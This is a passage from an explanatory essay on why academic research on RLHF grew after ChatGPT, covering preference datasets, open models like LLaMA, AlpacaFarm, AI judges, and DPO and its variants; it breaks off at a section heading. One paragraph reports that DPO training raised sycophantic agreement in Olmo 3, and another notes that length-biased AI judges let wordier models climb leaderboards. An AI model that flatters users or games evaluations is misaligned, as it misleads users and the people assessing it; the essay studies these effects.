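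Two later studies tested whether more fine-tuning alone could have matched preference training, by fine-tuning models on only the preferred answers from preference data. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, this lowered every score, while DPO, which paired the same answers with worse ones from a much smaller model, brought strong gains in mathematics and code. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), models fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's preferred answers won under 3% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while DPO models won between about 5% and 17%. The paper suggests that the preferred answers were not good enough to imitate. A model can evidently learn from the contrast between a better and a worse answer even when the better one is a poor example.

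In the *Olmo 3* experiment, the researchers assumed that the larger model's answer in each pair was better, rather than having people judge. The result is good evidence for preference learning but only indirect evidence for the human feedback that OpenAI's method is named for.

Other recent work reports greater benefits from supervised fine-tuning. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning alone often brought meaningful gains, especially in larger models, and that DPO without it often did no better than a large fine-tuned model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a literature review, reports that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning typically gives the best results when a reliable reward model is available.

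Preference training also has drawbacks that average scores can miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage, and that the rate stayed high through later training with verifiable rewards.

### What academics could have known in early 2023

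Academics in early 2023 had good reason to think RLHF was worth trying. OpenAI had published a comparison in which reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning, and Anthropic had described a similar system in detail. Academics had much weaker evidence that it would work for them. Both companies had tested large private models with labelers they managed themselves, and the first thorough public comparison on a single open model did not appear until more than a year later.

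ChatGPT's success could not fill that gap, because nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of it was due to RLHF. Yet interest in RLHF grew faster than the evidence. Lambert recalls that early in 2023 RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training as a whole.

It was still reasonable to study RLHF. Researchers who want to understand the best system available can start with the training method its makers describe, without first proving which parts matter, and doubt about a part is a reason to run experiments. But researchers who chose RLHF because ChatGPT used it were responding to both a result and a famous product. The view that academics followed demonstrated results best explains the choices of those who took up RLHF before December 2022, when the papers were their only evidence.

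## The case that academics followed data, open models and tools

In early 2022, even academics who believed in RLHF could do little with it beyond training models to write short summaries. To train a general assistant, a university group needed comparisons of answers to varied requests, a capable model whose weights it could train, working software and a cheap way to judge the results. Public versions of all four appeared or greatly improved between April 2022 and October 2023. According to the access view, these resources made the wave of papers possible, and their earlier absence would also explain why so few academics followed up on OpenAI's success with summaries in 2020.

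### Public preference data

OpenAI's public comparisons covered only short summaries and answers found with a web browser. Four later datasets were much broader. Stanford reported the count for its own dataset, and *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports the others.

| Dataset | Public by | Comparisons | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | April 2022 | 118,263 | Paid workers |
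| Stanford Human Preferences | March 2023 | 385,563 | Reddit users, by voting |
| OpenAssistant | April 2023 | 17,966 | Volunteers |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 340,025 | GPT-4 |

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three batches as its models improved. The last 22,000 or so were between answers from models already trained with RLHF. The labels were noisy, because Bai and colleagues chose workers for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenAI's summaries. The noise may be one reason the data helped so little when Ivison and colleagues tested it in 2024.

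Bai and colleagues argued that human preference data should be a public good. They had used OpenAI's summarization comparisons themselves and complained that few alignment researchers released their data. They recommended keeping alignment data separate from commercial data, because a company could cite its users' privacy as a reason for secrecy. They accepted that publishing a language model could do harm, but saw no similar argument against publishing preference data.

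Stanford's dataset needed no hired labelers. Stevens (2023), in *Predicting Helpful Responses*, places its creators at Stanford and the University of Washington. They collected pairs of replies to the same Reddit post. Early replies usually get more votes because more people see them, so if a later reply has the higher score, readers probably preferred it. The pairs cover 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to law. But people wrote all the replies, so they include no examples of language models' mistakes for a reward model to train on, and a popular reply can still be wrong. The legal position is also unclear. Stanford had no agreement with Reddit, whose terms leave ownership of posts with the users, and Stanford took no responsibility for what others did with the data.

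For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues recruited more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote both sides of conversations and ranked the replies. The project's website gave points for useful work and kept a "Trollboard" of suspicious contributors for moderators to check. A small number of volunteers did much of the work. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages but only about 18,000 comparisons. Kilcher and colleagues objected to a few laboratories monopolizing good data and released theirs under a permissive licence.

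Cui and colleagues also considered data the main obstacle to feedback learning in open-source work, and had GPT-4 do the labeling. For each of about 64,000 instructions, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 was given the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with reasons for its scores. Cui and colleagues described the result as the largest preference dataset, but their comparison left out Stanford's dataset, which has more pairs.

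### Models that outsiders could train

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models, to researchers. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the version with 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large. This 13-billion-parameter model was probably also large enough to avoid the loss of accuracy that Bai and colleagues had found in small models.

Most groups could use LLaMA without spending much. On 13 March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues reported in *Alpaca* that they had fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 example answers for less than $600. According to Futurism, generating the examples with OpenAI's API cost less than $500, and training cost less than $100. In early tests, Alpaca behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003. But Alpaca was trained only to imitate examples, so its success was also a reason to do without RLHF.

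Licences still limited how people could use open models. *Mini-Giants* (2023), a review of small open models, notes that LLaMA's licence allowed only research use. Pythia, a set of models with up to 12 billion parameters, came out two months after LLaMA under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. This licence made Pythia attractive to projects such as OpenAssistant, even though it was trained on only about a quarter as much text as LLaMA.

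Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2 in July 2023. According to *SAFT* (2025), a study that used the model, the licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission and bars anyone from using the model's outputs to train a competing language model. UltraFeedback includes answers from three Llama 2 chat models, so the second restriction could affect companies that want to train on the dataset. Mistral 7B, which a French start-up released under Apache 2.0 in September 2023, had neither restriction.

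Other models were available before LLaMA. Stanford built its reward models on Google's FLAN-T5. Early in their work on *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used a 6-billion-parameter version of OPT, which Meta had released in May 2022. A determined group could therefore have started on RLHF for general instructions that summer, with Anthropic's comparisons and a weaker base model, though LLaMA later made such work more likely to succeed.

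### Software for the reinforcement learning step

Code for RLHF on language models had been public since 2019, but outsiders could not rely on it. OpenAI archived its 2019 code with a warning that it "may no longer work". TRL, a library that began in 2020 with GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face, offered an alternative. The research toolkit RL4LMs came out in October 2022 and trlX at about the same time, also before ChatGPT. Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat in April 2023. OpenRLHF later made larger models easier to train by spreading PPO's four networks across many GPUs.

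Dubois and colleagues still based their PPO program on OpenAI's 2019 code. The usual way of rescaling advantage estimates, which measure how much better an answer was than expected, made training unstable with small batches, so they had to change it. They also started the value function from the reward model, which worked much better than starting from the fine-tuned language model. OpenAI had described this choice in the InstructGPT paper but had not released the code.

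Software was therefore a smaller obstacle than data or models. A skilled group could adapt the old code but could not easily tell whether a disappointing result came from the method or from a bug in its own program. A reference implementation that others had tested would have helped.

### Testing simulated feedback in AlpacaFarm

In May 2023, Dubois and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, introduced AlpacaFarm to try to remove three obstacles to academic work on RLHF: the cost of human comparisons, the lack of a trustworthy automatic evaluation, and the lack of tested code to build on. AlpacaFarm uses OpenAI's language models to choose the better of two answers, and researchers use these choices to train and compare models.

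The researchers first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, for labelers to compare. Sixteen Amazon Mechanical Turk workers supplied the human labels. The researchers had chosen them for agreeing with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time in a test. The simulated labels came from 13 combinations of a prompt with GPT-4, ChatGPT or text-davinci-003.

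The simulated labelers agreed with the majority of three human workers 65% of the time, and a fourth human worker did so 66% of the time. A single GPT-4 prompt did slightly better, at 68%, but the researchers chose the less accurate group because it was more like people, while GPT-4 alone was too consistent. With human labels, over-optimization eventually made the policy worse, but with GPT-4's labels the policy kept improving throughout training. Someone who used only GPT-4 would have wrongly concluded that choosing the best of 1,024 answers was much better than PPO.

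To imitate human inconsistency, the researchers replaced the simulated verdict with a random choice in half of the training comparisons. This reversed a quarter of the verdicts on average and halved the cost, because the program needed only half as many answers from OpenAI's API. A thousand training comparisons cost $6, compared with about $300 for human workers.

The researchers then trained models with several methods, once on simulated labels and once on human labels. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's answers to those of text-davinci-003. Simulated labelers supplied any preference data and judged the answers in the first column, and people did both in the second.

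| Model or method | Simulated labelers | People |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no further training | 11% | 7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 37% | 44% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned further on preferred answers | 37% | 38% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45% | 51% |
| PPO | 47% | 55% |
| ChatGPT, with short answers | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-4, with short answers | 79% | 70% |

The two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. Some of that agreement came from easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against an untrained LLaMA. When only the models that the researchers had trained themselves were included, the correlation was 0.94, which is still high enough for choosing between methods.

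With human labels, PPO raised the fine-tuned model's score from 44% to 55%, the best result of any training method in the study. This gave academics early public evidence that RLHF could improve an open model. But most of the improvement over the base model came from the first 10,000 examples of supervised fine-tuning. Continuing to fine-tune on the answers people preferred lowered the score, as it later did in the *Olmo 3* experiment.

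Length explains at least part of PPO's gain. PPO training raised the average answer from about 280 characters to more than 600, and people preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. This bias also explains why people preferred the small PPO model to ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to keep its answers short. In a similar test without that limit, ChatGPT scored 89% and the PPO model 44%.

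Longer answers were not always more accurate. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the fine-tuned model answered only that the German people made it. After PPO training on simulated labels, the model gave a full history in which tribes, identified by name, arrived in about 2300 BC. Dubois and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether training had improved the models' knowledge or accuracy.

Cheap labels were also better for comparing methods than for training a finished assistant. When people rated the models, PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels scored 43%, slightly below the fine-tuned model it started from. PPO scored 50% with labels from GPT-4 alone and 55% with human labels. A group could use the simulator to find a good method, but it still needed to pay people for a final set of labels to train the best model.

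### AI models as judges

Judging costs more than labeling over the life of a project, because researchers have to judge every new model they train. Human judges cost Dubois and colleagues $242 for each model compared with text-davinci-003 on 805 test instructions, and simulated judges cost about $10. To check that the instructions were realistic, they also tested 11 systems on requests the public sent to Alpaca's online demo. The scores on the two sets were very closely correlated.

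The same team turned this automatic judging into a public ranking of models, AlpacaEval. MT-Bench, released in June 2023, uses GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 two-part questions. Chatbot Arena, which started that spring, uses unpaid human judges. A student could now train a model and get a score for it on the same day.

AI judges have biases, some of which they share with people. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated labelers, like human ones, preferred long answers and lists. They also tended to prefer the answer they saw first, and answers from the same model as the judge. Randomizing the order of the answers deals with the preference for the first one. A preference for long answers is harder to remove, and a method could rank higher on a leaderboard by making a model wordier. AlpacaEval added a correction for length in 2024, after academics had used the uncorrected scores for about a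 year.

### What a small project cost

To see how much these releases saved, suppose a group wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on 10,000 new comparisons, using ten different settings, and then judge the models. Dubois and colleagues needed less than two hours for a PPO run on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Assuming an A100 costs $4 an hour, each run costs less than $64. The other prices are what the Alpaca and AlpacaFarm teams paid.

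| Item | Own data and human judges | Public data and AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples | Up to $500 | Free |
| 10,000 comparisons | $3,000 | $60 |
| Ten PPO runs | Up to $640 | Up to $640 |
| Judging ten models | $2,420 | $97 |
| Total | About $6,600 | About $800 |

The total falls by almost 90%, but many university groups could have paid $6,600, so human labels made a project of this size more expensive without preventing it. The first column also assumes that the group already has a model as good as LLaMA, which would have cost far more than its budget to train. *Mini-Giants* cites an estimate of millions of dollars for GPT-3. On these figures, the access view depends more on open weights than on cheap labels.

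Cheap labels matter more to a group that tries many ideas. Judging 100 models would cost $24,200 with human judges and less than $1,000 with AI judges. The group would also need new comparisons whenever it changed its starting model. Data from a specialist company would cost far more than data from crowdworkers.

### Did demand come before the tools?

People often build tools because others already want them, so the tools may be an effect of the wave of research. Among those who built them, Kilcher and colleagues cited ChatGPT's success in the first sentence of their summary, and Dubois and colleagues cited it in theirs. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) wrote in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that learning from human feedback had become very popular because of models such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. If ChatGPT prompted both the tools and the papers,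 the tools seem less like a separate explanation for the papers and more like one of the ways ChatGPT's fame led to them.

This objection does not apply to everything on the list. OpenAI's code, TRL, RL4LMs and Anthropic's comparisons all came out before ChatGPT. LLaMA came out less than three months after ChatGPT, so Meta had probably planned it earlier. Meta said it released the model to speed up research on language models and to help reduce known problems such as toxicity and bias. LLaMA is therefore the best candidate for a cause that did not depend on ChatGPT's fame, and it was also the item academics could least afford to make themselves.

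Tools that people built in response to demand can still increase the number of papers. A student who heard of RLHF through ChatGPT in December 2022 might have given up after a week with OpenAI's archived code, but could have finished a project with AlpacaFarm six months later. That student would have needed both ChatGPT's fame and the software, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

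A harder problem for the access view is that open weights helped nearly every kind of research on language models. With LLaMA, a group could study how to compress a model, fine-tune it on medical questions or look for bias, and RLHF was one of the more difficult uses. LLaMA can explain why academics wrote many more papers on training language models, but not why so many of those papers were about human preferences. Under the access view, the explanation for that has to be the preference datasets and RLHF software, which cost less to make than LLaMA and were more often made in response to demand.

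### The shortage of human feedback

Much of the new work was called reinforcement learning from human feedback but did not use human feedback. In AlpacaFarm's simulated experiments and in UltraFeedback, OpenAI's models supplied the preferences. Researchers could use these labels to study the same algorithms, but they learned what people wanted only to the extent that GPT-4 could predict it.

GPT-4 predicted human preferences fairly well. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four sets of human choices. It picked the answer that people preferred 66.8% of the time, and 71.0% when they added human comparisons to its training data. Two earlier open reward models averaged about 58% and 60%. On two of the three datasets where both had scores, the 71.0% model came close to Meta's 70-billion-parameter reward model for Llama 2. On the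 third, Stanford's Reddit data, it was well behind, with 73.7% against 80.0%.

Cui and colleagues had to use the scores published in Meta's paper because Meta had not released its reward model. Meta had also collected its own comparisons. According to *Llama 2* (2023), people labeled new data every week as the model improved, and the conversations they labeled were longer and had more turns than those in the public datasets. So companies were still ahead of universities in human data at the height of the academic boom. In October 2023 Lambert and colleagues complained that developers credited reward models with much of RLHF's success but rarely released them or evaluated them rigorously.

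Open human preference data is still scarce. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Taken literally, this is incorrect, because OpenAssistant released models, rankings, code and the instructions it gave volunteers in 2023, but Lambert may mean more recent and more capable models. The largest recent public sets of human preferences he names are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

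Cost is one reason for the shortage. Another is that data companies' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. According to Lambert, many new teams avoid human data altogether and use AI feedback or a reward model that someone else has trained.

Public research still uses human judgements, but academics can get them more easily for testing than for training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists several public tests from 2025 with human labels. In HelpSteer3 and SCAN-HPD, the answer with the most human votes counts as the better one, while LitBench uses the number of upvotes on social media.

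Academics wrote many papers while fresh human preferences remained scarce, so a plentiful supply of them can't explain the research. Academics needed a large supply of comparisons from any source that agreed reasonably well with people, and by late 2023 they had one. They still had little chance to study how a company chooses its labelers, what it tells them to reward, and how those choices affect the finished model.

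## Direct preference optimization and the spread of cheaper methods

By May 2023 an academic group could download a capable model and a large set of comparisons, but the reinforcement learning step was still hard to run. That month Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed how to skip it in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They proved that a language model can be trained directly on preference data, using a loss as simple as the one for training a reward model, with the same optimal solution as RLHF. Lambert credits their method, DPO, with starting "an entire academic movement".

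### From a reward to a loss

DPO keeps RLHF's objective, including the KL penalty with its weight β. The best policy for that objective is the reweighted starting model described earlier:

best(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer to a prompt, and best(y) and start(y) are the probabilities that the best policy and the starting model assign to it. Z is the sum of start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers had known this formula for years but could not easily use it, because nobody can compute a sum over every text a model might write.

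Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward:

r(y) = β × log(best(y) / start(y)) + β × log Z

The first term is β times the change in the answer's log-probability between the starting model and the best policy. The second contains the unknown Z, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the second term cancels:

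P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (change in A − change in B)))

The earlier example with a rambling answer, a helpful answer and gibberish shows that this works. With β at 1, the best policy raised the helpful answer from 29.99% to 75% and cut the rambling one from 70% to 24%. Before rounding, their log-probabilities changed by +0.92 and −1.08, a difference of 2, which is exactly the gap between their scores. Someone with only the two models' probabilities could therefore work out the gap in reward.

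The policy being trained takes the place of the unknown best policy in the formula. As with a reward model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice. Training is then a classification problem of predicting which of two answers the person preferred.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of a preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The preferred answer is now about seven times as likely as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the predicted preference is 62% and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both changes were zero, so the prediction was 50% and the loss 0.69.

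Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is larger when the model gives a higher probability to the wrong choice (38% for this pair), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less effect. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The DPO paper also proved that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent any set of preferences that fits the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO therefore shares that formula's weakness of treating disagreement between people as noise. The proof concerns the ideal solution, so PPO and DPO can still produce different models when trained on the same limited data.

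### What DPO removed

DPO needs no separate reward model and no value function, and the policy writes nothing during training.

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in memory | 4 | 2 |
| Separate reward model | Yes | No |
| Policy writes new answers during training | Yes | No |
| Material for the last stage | Prompts | Prompts with pairs of judged answers |

Direct preference optimization uses two networks, the policy and the frozen starting model. Lambert points out that calculating and storing the starting model's probabilities for the whole dataset in advance halves the peak memory. Training without generating new answers also saves a lot of time, because a language model produces text one token at a time but can process a finished answer all at once.

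The drawback is that DPO learns only from a fixed set of answers, often generated by other models. If the model being trained develops a new fault, nothing in the data corrects it.

DPO was not the first method of this kind. Lambert names SLiC-HF as the first modern one, but it did not catch on.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preferences and the true reward. DPO earned more reward than the other methods at every level of KL divergence, including a version of PPO trained on the true reward.

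The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, using the comparisons OpenAI had released in 2020. In GPT-4's evaluations, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

DPO had a small lead over PPO at summarizing Reddit posts. Human volunteers who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when the researchers asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when they also asked which was more concise. The researchers used the second question for their main results because GPT-4's answers to it were closer to people's.

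For the third task, dialogue, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's comparisons. They tried a public PPO model for comparison, but found no prompt or sampling setting that made it better than the base Pythia model. As a substitute for PPO, they had a fine-tuned model write 128 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method, with far less computing per question. The public model's poor performance is also evidence that outsiders still found PPO hard to use in early 2023.

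All the human preferences in the training data came from two datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had released. Without these, Rafailov and colleagues would have had to collect human preferences themselves or test DPO only on artificial ones.

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

According to Lambert, nobody trained a clearly influential model with DPO until the autumn of 2023. The first was Zephyr, from a team at Hugging Face. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they paired the answer that GPT-4 had scored highest with one of the other three, chosen at random, which gave more variety than always using the lowest-scored one.

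They set β to 0.1 and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 0.0000005, one-fortieth of the rate they used for supervised fine-tuning. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, which would cost at most about $260 at $4 per GPU-hour.

The table compares Zephyr with other models on two tests in which GPT-4 judges the answers. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10, and AlpacaEval gives the share of answers that GPT-4 prefers to text-davinci-003's.

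| Model | Parameters | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Xwin-LM | 7 billion | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not public | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | Not public | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Zephyr, a model that a small team could train in an afternoon, beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench without any new human labels. Only part of its score came from DPO. The same Mistral model scored 6.64 with supervised fine-tuning alone, already close to Llama 2 Chat. One pass through the preference data raised this to 7.00, and a run of three passes produced the final model. When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO directly to the base model, it scored 4.76 and did not learn the format of a conversation.

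GPT-4 had also supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr, so it was scoring a model trained on its own judgments. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged this bias, and they found Zephyr much worse than the commercial models at mathematics and code. They also had not tried to make it safe. In later tests at the Allen Institute for AI, Zephyr produced toxic text in response to 64% of prompts designed to provoke it, while Llama 2 Chat almost never did.

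Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) published those tests a month after Zephyr, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, a study of whether Zephyr's recipe would work on larger models. They applied the same data and settings to three sizes of Llama 2 that they had already fine-tuned, and called the resulting models Tülu 2. Each table cell gives the result before and after DPO.

| Parameters | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Questions in many languages | Average answer length |
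|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 1,248 → 1,437 |
| 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 1,034 → 1,414 |
| 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

Ivison and colleagues were surprised that Zephyr's settings worked at all three model sizes. They described the largest model as the first stable use of DPO at 70 billion parameters. Training it took about a week on a 512-core machine, so DPO had made training at this scale simpler, but it still required a lot of computing.

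The gains were mostly in chat. Scores for factual knowledge barely changed, and the 70-billion-parameter model's average over seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1, mainly because it got much worse at answering questions in other languages. Ivison and colleagues attributed this to the training data, which was mostly in English. Longer answers may account for some of the improvement on AlpacaEval, since its judge tends to rate them higher.

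Companies then adopted the academic method. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

### The variants

Researchers soon modified DPO, and Lambert describes 2024 as a year of "never-ending variants on the algorithm". A new variant often changes only a few lines of code, and a student can test it on public data within hours. The table shows four of the best-known variants.

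| Method | Training data | Starting model needed during training | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Aims for a fixed gap between the answers |
| KTO | Single answers, marked good or bad | Yes | Needs no pairs |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Combines fine-tuning and preference training |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Uses the average log-probability per token |

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses overfitting. Most pairs are judged only once, so the data make it seem that everyone would prefer the winner. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win is certain only if the gap in reward is infinite, so DPO keeps raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's. IPO instead penalises the squared distance between the gap in log-probability changes and a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. The pair in the worked example has a gap of exactly 5, so IPO would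 not change it, while DPO would keep widening it.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains against losses. It raises the probability of answers marked good and lowers that of answers marked bad, with a separate weight for each group. It doesn't need pairs of answers, so a company could use it with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window, which rate one answer at a time.

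Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. The term compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers. An answer's odds are the probability that the model writes it divided by the probability that it doesn't. ORPO needs one training stage instead of two and keeps only one model in memory.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the starting model. It uses an answer's average log-probability per token as the reward, so that length alone does not change the score, and requires the preferred answer to outscore the other by a set margin. Without a starting model to constrain the policy, the risk of overfitting is greater. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that training SimPO to convergence is unsafe. The margin also adds a setting to choose. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why SimPO's two settings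 are hard to get right and proposes a variant with one setting that can be calculated from the data.

Other variants address a side effect of DPO, which is that the preferred answer can become less likely during training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 6, the loss would be the same 0.47 as in the worked example. Lambert reports that both probabilities tend to fall in practice, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers unlike anything in the training data. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was at the start of training. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model trained with this variant.

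Some variants are more similar than their names suggest. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) used algebra to reduce their formulas to a standard form and placed SimPO and ORPO in the same class, but KTO could not be reduced this way.

### Whether the variants were better

New variants usually beat DPO in the experiments published with them. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods, including DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO. They started every method from the same fine-tuned model and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Their main tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the UltraFeedback dataset.

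After this tuning, every other method did about as well as DPO or worse. The most important factor was whether a loss depended on the gap between the two answers, as DPO's does, or pushed each answer up or down separately. ORPO did better with a separate fine-tuning stage first, although avoiding that stage was much of its appeal. The methods differed mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that advantages reported in earlier papers often disappear under equal conditions.

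Careless tuning of DPO could easily have produced such advantages. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five sizes of the Qwen3 model with many combinations of β and learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons, but would beat the model before DPO in only 73%. The worst combinations left the model worse than before DPO.

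Settings that worked well for one model or dataset often failed on another. The usual shortcut, choosing the settings with the lowest loss on held-out data, also worked badly, and for the smallest model it picked the combination that did worst on chat tests. The best settings also depended on the model's purpose. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for chat was a fifth of the best one for tests of knowledge and reasoning. Mahadik and colleagues found that they could identify promising settings after 20 to 30% of training, so a small group can save compute by not finishing every run.

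Rafailov and colleagues had written that DPO worked with "virtually no tuning", and on their own tasks it did. The later results suggest that they happened to choose good settings, or that their tasks didn't require careful tuning.

Preference data matters at least as much as the algorithm. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained models on five preference datasets with the same procedure. A set of programming comparisons helped mainly with code and did worse than general datasets such as UltraFeedback on mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the data and the starting model. If he is right, many of the 2024 papers on variants addressed one of the less important decisions in training, perhaps because it was the cheapest to study.

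### DPO against PPO

Since the first DPO paper, the evidence has shifted toward a small advantage for PPO. In the 2024 comparison *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the best version of PPO slightly outperformed DPO, with the help of a much larger reward model. Lambert, who worked on that study, concludes from several reports that DPO and related methods are "a hair behind".

The Bielik developers, however, built a Polish reward model and trained with PPO, and the result was no better than with DPO. This is one team's result with one reward model, and the quality of the reward model limits what PPO can achieve. But many groups faced the same risk that the extra work PPO required would bring no improvement.

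PPO's advantage probably comes from training on the current policy's outputs. Several later methods give DPO some of the same benefit by having the current model generate new answers between or during rounds of training and collecting new judgments of those answers. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that such repeated rounds improve on ordinary DPO. They also bring back the work of generating and judging answers, which is much of the work DPO had saved.

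### Why DPO took five months to catch on

Zephyr used the algorithm that Rafailov and colleagues had published in May. Tunstall and colleagues applied it to a base model and a preference dataset that were only weeks old, using a low learning rate that worked.

Lambert puts most weight on the learning rate. The Qwen3 experiments make that plausible, since they show that bad settings can erase all of DPO's gains. But the right learning rate alone would probably not have been enough. In the 2024 comparison, DPO gained much less from Anthropic's preference data than from UltraFeedback. A group that found the right rate in June 2023 would have had only the weaker kind of data, and might have seen little reason to continue.

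The delay supports the access view, but groups needed know-how, in this case a good learning rate, as well as data and open weights they could download. Anyone with a few GPUs could have searched for a good learning rate that summer at little cost, but after a disappointing first run, they couldn't tell whether the method, the data or a single setting was at fault. Once Zephyr's code and settings were public, other groups could start from a recipe that worked.

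Lambert was an author of both Zephyr and Tülu 2, but he has some support from Christopher Manning, one of the Stanford researchers behind DPO. Lambert recalls that Manning thanked him for "saving DPO".

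## The case that academics followed the fame and money of chat assistants

The salience view is that ChatGPT gave academics a motive to study human preferences. Cheaper methods made such research easier, but they don't explain why so many academics wanted to do it. The InstructGPT paper had been public for almost nine months when ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI released no new experiment with ChatGPT, so the published evidence for RLHF was much the same in January 2023 as in October 2022. Yet Lambert writes in the preface to the Manning edition of his book that RLHF "burst onto the scene" after ChatGPT's release.

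ChatGPT changed what researchers could gain from studying RLHF. A student who chose the subject in early 2023 could hope for citations, a company internship and a job. The evidence differs for each incentive, and some of the incentives were already strong before ChatGPT.

### Changing direction in December 2022

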